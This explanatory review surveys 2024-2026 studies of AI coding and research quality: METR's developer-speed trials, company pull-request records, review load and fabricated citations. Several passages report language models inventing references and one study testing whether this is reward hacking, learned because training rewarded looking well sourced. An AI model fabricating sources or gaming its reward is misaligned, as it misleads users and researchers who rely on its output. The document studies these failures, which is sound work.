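# Measured quality of AI-assisted software and research work, 2024 to 2026

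## What is measured, and how

Language models are programs trained on large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, programmers, lawyers and scientists have used them for a growing share of their work. Researchers have tried to measure the quality of the results by counting defects in code, references to sources that don't exist, and experiments that experts find seriously flawed. Their findings differ considerably, partly because the tools changed quickly and partly because the studies measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on programmers' productivity alone and found 187 measures, of which a typical study used five.

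### From completing lines to writing whole changes

In 2024 programmers usually worked with an AI assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, that suggested the next lines of code in their editor as they typed. AI agents spread in the first half of 2025. Given a task description, an agent such as Claude Code or Codex edits files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again, and it can deliver a finished change.

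The shift from assistants to agents also made some AI use visible to outsiders. An accepted suggestion from an assistant looks like any other line of code, but agents often leave traces, such as a co-author signature. *Agentic Much?* (2026) used these traces to estimate that 16% to 23% of 129,134 projects on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, had adopted an agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a later estimate of 22% to 29% for February 2026.

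Google's chief executive said AI generated 25% of the company's new code in 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company for 28 months, by the end of which about 90% of proposed changes were labeled "AI-authored". Across GitHub, agents started 17% of proposed changes in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to GitHub's own count, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

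These percentages can't be compared directly, because one is a share of code, another a share of labelled changes and another a share of first drafts. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also warns against comparing Google's figure with Microsoft's, which was 20% to 30% of the code in some repositories in 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, adds that such disclosures measure adoption rather than effect. They don't show whether a company's software got better or worse.

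Figures on quality also go out of date quickly. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 supplied did not exist, against 18% for GPT-4, a drop of two thirds from one model to the next. Kadam (2026) points out in *Beyond Passing Tests* that testing a technique on GPT-3.5 in 2023 reveals little about its value for a 2026 model. Careful studies take months, and new models come out in the meantime. The newest release in the records of He and colleagues was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By late October, Microsoft was comparing GitHub's coding tool with Claude Opus 5.5, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe*. An old figure can still show how an error arises, or whether a check catches it, but it can't be used as today's error rate.

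Even with good records, it is sometimes impossible to tell which model caused an improvement or a decline. He and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of three model releases on output, then ran the same calculation for a month with no release and found an effect as large as those estimated for the real releases.

### The path of a code change

Suppose a developer prompts an agent to fix an export button that fails on large files. The agent finds and edits the relevant files, runs the project's tests, and saves the edits as a commit, which records them under an author's name. The developer or the agent then opens a pull request, which proposes merging the change into the project. Automated checks run, and in code review another person or program examines the change and approves it or requests corrections. Many projects protect their main branch, the official version of the code, so that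 the hosting site blocks merges until a review or a required check has passed. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, can then merge the change. If the export button now fails on small files as well, someone writes a follow-up fix or reverts the change, which means undoing it with another change.

Each step leaves a record that researchers can count, but it is easy to read too much into these records. "Reviewed" may mean that a colleague spent an hour on the change or only clicked a button. He et al. therefore separate reviews that contain a human-written comment from silent approvals, and they filter out software accounts, which produced about 38% of the review entries at their company. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey in which 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote.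 That figure is rough because the survey had only 377 respondents and its sponsor sells AI code review. Reviewers also used to assume that they could ask the author questions, but *Agentic process evidence* points out that this is no longer possible once an agent's session ends.

The share of pull requests that get merged is a poor measure of quality because if reviewers become more lenient, bad changes go through and the merge rate still looks healthy. Reverts are more informative because they happen after a change has been merged. Still, a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change rather than patch it. He and colleagues note that reverts and follow-up fixes miss many defects, outages and maintainability problems, and that a growing volume of pull requests lowers the share that are reverts. A flat revert rate is decent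 evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weak evidence that it held.

### How a reference can look right and not exist

A language model generates a reference the same way it generates other text, piece by piece, with each piece a probable continuation of the text before it. Unless the developer has added a search tool, the model does not look anything up. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and got a correctly formatted reference to a nonexistent 2010 article. Some of the author names came from one real paper, the start of the title came from another, and the journal was real. The rest of the title and the numbers in the reference had no source.

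Niimi then had the model generate 100 references on twenty topics in computer science, without search. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but got details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, which Niimi uses as a stand-in for how often its details occur in the training text. Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced bibliographic records almost word for word. It needed far more repetition to get journals and page numbers right than titles and first authors.

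Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. They imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker: a statement counts as "valid" if the model assigns it a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

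$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err_quiz is the share of the quiz it gets wrong, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which tends to be small after the first stage of training. For an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, there is no pattern to learn, so the quiz error is large, and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, so the subtracted fraction is small. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model fresh from that stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Volume and page numbers look like facts of the same sort. The result does not make invention inevitable, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

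Later training could in principle teach models to say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so developers who tune models for such scores will get models that guess.

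Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a related idea, that models fabricate citations because training rewarded them for appearing well sourced. The study used 900 questions and twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before the later stages to 56.7% after them. Explicitly asking for citations raised it sharply in the later versions but not in the early ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. These results appear to support the idea, but the registered prediction that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest failed. Naboulsi also concedes that simple obedience to the request could explain the pattern, and calls the reward explanation "possibly, but not proven". The models were also fairly small, well below the leading commercial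 models.

Web search does not eliminate citation errors, because the model still writes out the entry and can corrupt the data as it does so (*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, 2026). In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, for the bibliographic entries of 931 papers. Accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when they could search. Some entries had one wrong field, and others described the wrong paper altogether.

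Outright invention of references may be the less common failure. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 58% of the references classed as hallucinated were probably real works, 31% were near misses, about 5% were loose blends of real works and 6% were pure fabrications. Counting all four groups gives a rate about nine times as high as counting only the last two.

### Five kinds of evidence

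**Randomized trials** assign AI access to people or tasks by chance. Differences in skill and difficulty then even out on average, so the remaining difference is the tool's effect. Trials also guard against relying on impressions, which matters because Wittig and colleagues found more positive effects in studies of developers' perceptions than in objective measurements. But trials tend to be small and short, and people who depend on AI may refuse to join if they could lose access to it. According to *Vibe Coding*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called part of its February 2026 follow-up on programming speed "very weak evidence" after flagging such selection effects.

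**Difference-in-differences studies** compare how much developers change after adopting AI with how much non-adopters change over the same period, without assigning anyone at random. If developers who adopt an agent go from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while colleagues who don't adopt go from 8 to 10, the estimated effect is 5 minus 2, or 3 extra pull requests a month. The method can cover years of real work and hundreds of companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applies it to 718. It depends on an assumption called parallel trends, that without AI the adopters would have changed as much as the others did. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, but they can't rule out that the keenest developers changed their habits in the same month they adopted the tool.

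The size of the estimated effect can also depend on the statistical method. He and colleagues find in their simplest model that adoption raised a developer's output by about 42%. The estimate falls to about 22% after controlling for whatever affected everyone in a given month. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. They think these last two estimates understate an effect that grows with use, which is plausible. The direction of the effect is more reliable than any of the four estimates of its size.

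**Benchmarks with hidden tests** give a model a fixed set of tasks and run its code against tests it has not seen. They cost little to run, and anyone can repeat them on a new model the week it comes out. Their weakness is contamination, which happens when tasks and solutions leak into training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of repairs to real software, the best system had reached 97% by September 2026, but OpenAI had already abandoned the benchmark in February as "increasingly contaminated". Contamination can inflate scores and also produce false findings. Kadam found that techniques for improving code lowered its correctness by up to 10 points on one old benchmark, but caused no such loss on programming contests held after the models' training had ended. Tests also cover only some aspects of quality. On a speed benchmark that Kadam cites, GPT-4's programs took on average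 about three times as long to run as human-written ones.

**Audits of published work** check finished items, such as a year's accepted papers, one by one. They show what reached readers, and because the total number of items is known, they can give an error rate. An audit may not reveal whether AI caused a given error, since people also get references wrong. An audit's own errors can also make the measured rate too high or too low. Naboulsi used an AI model with web search to decide whether cited works existed. When the search worked badly, the model failed to confirm real works, so the fabrication rates from that period are upper bounds. He contrasts this with a detector of improper shortcuts that missed 39% of the cases experts had confirmed, which makes its rates lower bounds. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) adds a third label, "unresolved", between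 existing and fabricated, because a reference that no database contains may still be real.

**Registers of known failures** list failures that someone found and reported. The CVE catalogue does this for software vulnerabilities, and similar lists cover court filings that cite invented cases. A register shows that a failure happens and what it looks like, often in detail. Its total is a lower bound, and it omits work that was fine. A register may grow because there are more errors, more use of AI or more people looking for errors.

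### Counts, rates and baselines

A count of faults doesn't measure reliability unless the number of changes is also known. Suppose agents at an invented company write 600 changes in one month, and engineers trace 30 faults to them. The error rate is 5%, but it would be 1% if the agents had written 3,000 changes. Whether 5% is bad depends on the rate for people. In the same month, the engineers write 400 changes by hand and trace 24 faults to those, a rate of 6%. The agents' changes have more faults in total but a slightly lower error rate. This comparison is fair only if the work was similar, and it may not be if the engineers kept the payment system for themselves and gave the agents routine updates. Both rates are also lower bounds, because they include only the faults that somebody found.

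The unit counted matters just as much, because it changes the measured accuracy of the same output. In the experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, the models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the bibliography entries were right in every field. The second figure is more relevant to an author who pastes in whole entries.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines human review of pull requests in the public code of AI developers. Pull requests with traces of AI were less likely than others to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts had produced it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the heaviest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, compared with about 80% for pull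 requests without AI. But the same group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any of the AI traces appear, so the 50-point gap overstates how far its rate fell.

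## Randomized trials of programming speed

Most early trials of AI assistants gave every programmer the same exercise, randomly chose who could use the tool, and timed both groups. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers from the freelance platform Upwork to write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, as 21% to 89%, so the size of the gain was very uncertain even for this one task.

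A simple web server is also an easy task for a language model. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the training text probably contained many similar programs and that participants could see the tests their code had to pass.

Exercises inside companies found smaller but still large gains. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found that Google engineers worked about 21% faster with three AI features than without them. The trial had 96 engineers and a more complex task, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026). At ANZ Bank, about 100 people solved algorithmic problems in Python during a six-week experiment. Those with an AI assistant were 42.3% faster on average, and *Echoes of AI* (2025) notes that those least proficient in Python benefited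 most.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers doing ordinary work instead of exercises at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturing company. Developers with access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week, made 14% more code updates and compiled their code 38% more often, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Less experienced developers gained more. The effect probably differed between firms, since *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* cites estimates of 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests per week at Microsoft but 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

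Becker and colleagues doubt that counting pull requests measures productivity, because a developer can split the same work into more of them. More basically, the early trials are out of date. They tested tools that completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) observes, and none tested agents.

### METR's 2025 trial

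Becker and colleagues at METR wanted real tasks and a measure that wordier code or smaller pull requests could not inflate. They recruited 16 developers from open-source projects that averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real work waiting in the project, such as bug fixes and new features, and split long tasks into pieces of about two hours or less. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could not use any generative AI. The developers recorded their screens and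 reported the time they spent, including time on corrections after code review.

Chance assigned tasks rather than people, so every developer worked both ways. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues then estimated the effect with a regression:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI} + \delta \log \hat{T} + \varepsilon$$

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, T̂ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI (a proxy for the task's difficulty), and ε is everything else. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI.

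AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer in the raw averages, but random assignment had given that group slightly harder tasks. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The regression corrects for this difference by including the developers' forecasts. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, which includes both a very small slowdown and a large one but excludes a speedup.

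### Felt and measured speed

Becker and colleagues asked the developers, as well as experts in economics and machine learning, to predict the result, and hardly any of them expected a slowdown. The experts were given details of the study and offered money for accurate predictions.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
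| Developers, forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After dozens of hours of timed work, the developers still thought that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that tasks with AI took about 56% longer than the developers had expected (1.19 divided by 0.76 is about 1.56).

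The developers misjudged AI's average effect, but their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks for which they forecast the largest savings, a third of the time or more.

One possible reason developers misjudged their time is that working with AI can feel easier without being faster. Some said it took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A person might reasonably accept somewhat slower work if it is less tiring. But that would better explain why they liked the tool than the misjudgment itself.

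The trial gives good reason to distrust self-reported speedups, including recent ones. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to be skeptical of the size of that estimate. The error found in 2025 can't be used to calculate a correction, though, because the tools, the people and the question were all different.

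### Why AI may have slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten.

Overoptimism about the AI probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers were free to stop using it, but they apparently didn't notice that it was slowing them down.

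The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One spent at least an hour on AI attempts before discarding all the changes and doing the task by hand. Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds and found that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle somewhat more often.

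The remaining three factors concern the match between these developers and their projects. First, a developer who has worked on a project for five years needs little help with it. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developer already knew how to do, and several developers said AI helped most with unfamiliar ones. One developer was using a feature of Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, for the first time and estimated that it would have taken three more hours without AI. Second, the projects were large and about ten years old on average, and developers reported that AI did worse in big, complicated code. Third, much of what a maintainer knows is not written down, such as why an odd-looking line must stay for the sake of older software.

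Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative, which seems right, because with 16 developers, comparisons between subgroups are very noisy. It is still plausible that AI helped developers least when they knew their code this well. This also fits the earlier trials, where programmers new to a task or a language tended to gain more. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

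### Objections to the result

There is little evidence that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and dropping each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks changed little. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. After publication, a second developer told Becker and colleagues about having misreported their own experience, which was more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and combining the two brings the estimated effect for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle whether long practice helps.

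Old models are a weaker explanation, because developers did most of the work in February and March 2025 and mainly used Claude models that were among the best available at the time. This supports treating the trial as a measurement of early 2025, but it also makes the trial a poor guide to what came later.

The extra time developers took with AI does not seem to have gone into added features or polish. They wrote 47% more lines of code with AI, relative to the forecast size of the task, but the difference was not statistically significant, and more lines may just mean wordier code. Developers who said their tasks had grown with AI were slowed down less than the others. If added work explained the slowdown, they should have been slowed down more. The pull requests also looked similar in quality with and without AI.

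Some objections concern the measurements. Developers reported their own times, but the slowdown was nearly the same when calculated from the lengths of screen recordings (25%) as from reported times on the same tasks (24%). Among developers who finished all their assigned tasks, the slowdown was 21%. About 12% of tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate the time they would take after review. When they chose estimates to favor one side or the other, the slowdown ranged from 14% to 23%. They found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was prohibited.

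The researchers could not rule out some other explanations for the result. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they might have done the tasks without AI when they were most alert. Several also said that taking part in the study sometimes led them to use AI more than was sensible.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the effect of AI would differ in a repeat of the trial with other developers and projects, beyond the random noise within each trial. A single trial can't show how large that variation is, so the reanalysis uses typical values from collections of medical and economic trials. With those values, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average across such groups of developers and projects is only 66% to 79%, and a repeat could plausibly find developers taking anywhere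 from 55% less time to 193% more with AI.

This is a serious objection to generalizing the trial's result to other programmers. It hardly affects the result for the developers and tasks studied, which is still about 19% in the reanalysis, with nearly the same interval. The very wide range predicted for a repeat of the trial also depends heavily on the borrowed values, and nobody knows whether the effects of AI tools vary across settings as much as those of medicines do.

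### The follow-up of February 2026

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and the same basic design. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data give "an unreliable signal" of the current effect of AI.

METR (2026) had data on 57 developers, 143 code bases and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who came from the first trial, the estimated change in time with AI was −18% (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers, it was −4% (interval −15% to +9%).

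METR reports changes in the time a task takes, so a minus sign means faster, although it confusingly writes of "a speedup of -18%". For the original developers, the estimate moved from 19% more time to 18% less in the follow-up. *Vibe Coding* states that the follow-up left this estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently a misreading of −18% as another slowdown of about the same size.

At face value, AI had become more useful to the returning developers, but both new intervals include zero. The small effect among the new recruits is a little surprising because some of their projects were smaller and younger, and the explanations for the 2025 slowdown would imply a larger benefit on such projects. The result may be due to chance, or to who took part and which tasks they submitted.

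### How selection distorts the estimate

By late 2025 many developers relied on agents, and more of them than before declined to join a trial that would make them do half of their tasks without AI. Those who declined tended to expect the most from AI. If their expectations were right, the trial lost the developers with the largest speedups and so underestimated the average speedup.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

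A trial can miss a large saving if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 10 hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand but only 2 with AI. All ten would take 120 hours by hand and 84 with AI, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that the developer submits.

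METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse because developers received less compensation for the inconvenience of working without AI. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, since part of the difference in their results could come from who was willing to take part for $50 an hour rather than from better tools.

Selection continued after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they abandoned mostly slow tasks, the remaining no-AI tasks were unusually quick, which again makes AI look less useful than it was.

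Parallel agents also make it unclear what counts as time spent on a task. A developer may give an agent a task, work on something else for 40 minutes, and then check the result for 5. Logging all 45 minutes makes the AI look slow, while logging only the 5 better reflects the developer's attention but leaves out the time lost switching between tasks. Developers may log this time differently, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

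AI can also change what people choose to work on. METR's May 2026 note on this, *Task Substitution and Uplift*, distinguishes the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose a developer starts producing charts that take half an hour with AI and would take five hours by hand. That is a tenfold speedup on charts, but if the charts are barely worth having, the gain in value is small. A trial that times tasks can't measure this gain. Some developers in the follow-up also said that the finished work differed in quality, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

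METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. Refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks all seem to make the estimates too low, provided that people expect the most from AI where it helps most. The 2025 trial gives some support for this assumption, since developers' forecasts were wrong on average but better at identifying the tasks on which AI did no harm. METR also thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing data concern the heaviest users, and statistical corrections can't recover the unrecorded times. Partly from conversations with participants, METR believes that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in early 2025, but its data are too weak to show how much more.

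### Trials with set tasks

METR considered going back to giving everyone the same task, so that developers couldn't withhold any. But a set task may resemble real work less closely.

Trials of this kind have continued, with varied results. In *Echoes of AI*, developers added a feature to a small Java application prepared by the researchers. According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, the trial had 151 participants, nearly all professionals, and AI cut the median completion time by 30.7%. Other developers then extended the code without AI and found the AI-assisted code about as easy to work with as code written by hand. Among people who already used AI every day, the time saving was 55.9%, but the trial did not assign habitual use at random, so practice may not be the cause. The application had roughly 2,000 lines, compared with more than a million in METR's projects, and the large gain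 fits the idea that AI helps more in small code bases.

An Anthropic trial had 52 software engineers work with a Python library that was new to them, which should have favored AI. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that the engineers with AI finished only marginally faster, so unfamiliarity alone evidently doesn't guarantee a large speedup. On a quiz about the concepts they had just used, the engineers with AI averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had worked by hand.

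Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, which took place over one day in August 2026 at a large Indian technology services firm. The trial randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, GitHub Copilot with only the smaller Claude Haiku model, or Copilot with stronger Claude models as well. Its outcome is the share of points earned on programming tasks in a fixed time, so it will measure how much people get right rather than how fast they finish. The registration contains no results.

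The design deals with several of METR's difficulties. Everyone gets the same tasks, and employees learned whether they would have AI only when they logged in, so their assignment could not affect whether they showed up. The tasks come from an application whose code was never online, which limits contamination. However, the researchers removed any task that the strongest available model solved at the first attempt. AI would presumably save the most work on those tasks, so the result may understate how much it helps in ordinary work. The group without AI is also small, with 849 people, and includes no one from non-coding jobs. The researchers thought it unfair to ask these employees to program without AI, so they assume a score of zero for them.

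### Comparing one model with another

Trials that compare AI tools with each other don't require anyone to give up AI. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a study from Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI in which 20 experienced Copilot users worked with both Copilot and an agent called OpenHands, in random order.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, shortening the running time of a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). Counting only active time makes it clear how to treat the minutes when an agent works unattended, which had been a problem in the follow-up.

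The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This ratio applies to one task and one level of performance, and might differ for an easier or harder target. The pilot also had no group working without AI, so its result can't be compared with the −18% and −4% from the earlier trial. Compared with working without AI, the speedup from Fable 5 would be about 1.8 times if Opus 4.6 had made no difference on this task, and about 3.6 times if Opus 4.6 had doubled a person's speed.

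## AI coding in companies: output, review and maintenance

Trials of programming speed measure how long individual tasks take, but a company also needs to know whether faster tasks lead to more working software. That depends on what happens after a developer or an agent writes the code, when colleagues review it, the company releases it, and other people have to change it, sometimes for years. Studies of company records and public code suggest that AI has greatly increased the amount of code but increased the amount of finished software much less.

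### An order to double output

He et al. studied a company that sells an online customer-support platform and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month, within twelve months by adopting AI. The company paid for AI tools without spending limits, and developers mainly used Cursor at first and Claude Code later.

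The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and more than twice as many, 44.3, in April 2026, the tenth month after the order. On the company's own measure, the increase was slightly larger, at 2.31 times. The 246 developers who were active throughout the study also more than doubled their output, so hiring more productive people doesn't explain the increase.

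Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only about 1.7 over the same period, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

He and colleagues found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting the same work into more pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was not concentrated in routine maintenance. With AI use at its April 2026 level, the estimated number of pull requests per developer was 1.8 times as high overall, 2.1 times as high for new features and 2.6 times as high for bug fixes.

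These checks make it unlikely that developers merely gamed the target, but they don't measure the value of the added code. Longer pull requests may contain wordier code. The additional bug fixes could have addressed old defects or new ones introduced by AI-written code. He et al. could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate was not statistically significant. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers on mature projects. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

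### How much of the doubling came from AI

He et al. don't attribute the whole doubling to AI. Their difference-in-differences design compares changes in output rather than levels, because early adopters were far more productive than other developers before they had the tools.

The estimates of 14% to 42% given earlier treat adoption as a single jump. But the effect grew as developers used AI more, so He and colleagues also fit a model with two parts, which can be written as

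$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here y is the number of pull requests developer i opens in month t, α is the developer's usual level, and λ is whatever affects everyone that month. A is 1 if the developer uses AI that month and 0 if not, C is the number of AI-written lines the developer has accumulated by the previous month, and ε is everything else. The estimate of β₁ is 0.11, an immediate gain of about 12%. At the April 2026 level of AI use, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which means 1.46 times the output without AI. This is the main estimate from He and colleagues. A less strict comparison, which does not remove all company-wide changes, gives about twice the output after nine months of use.

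The effect of accumulated use is harder to interpret. Developers who produce more code with AI automatically accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output could cause high use as well as the reverse. Motivation or a change of projects could also raise both. He and colleagues therefore trust the direction of this effect more than its size.

The usage logs were also incomplete. Of the 113 developers who appeared never to have adopted AI, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labeled AI-authored. Reclassifying these 36 and moving some other developers' adoption dates earlier raises the simplest estimate from about 42% to about 51%. The incomplete logs therefore led to an underestimate of AI's benefit, although the feedback between output and use could have inflated it.

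The evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests is good, but the estimated factor of 1.46 is uncertain even for this company. He et al. think it is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company had unlimited tool budgets, many new repositories and strong pressure to adopt AI.

### The load on reviewers

By April 2026, developers at the company were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

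| Review at the company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, but there were many more pull requests. The median reviewer gave roughly twice as many of these approvals as before and still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month. Most of the additional reviews were therefore approvals without comment, so reviewers could be missing more errors.

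After the order to double output, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of review. This suggests that reviewers had more to discuss or took longer to respond, not that they sent the code back more often.

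The company's overall delays later shrank, but mainly because fewer changes went through careful review. He et al. measured the 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge, which only the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded. For all pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. For those with a human-written review comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before volume surged. Overall delays can therefore fall while developers who want a colleague's detailed opinion still wait longer than before.

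Much of the checking happens before a pull request reaches a reviewer. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Participants reported spending less time on most development tasks, and 82% reported less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Because these results are self-reported, they are better evidence of what engineers now do than of how much time they save.

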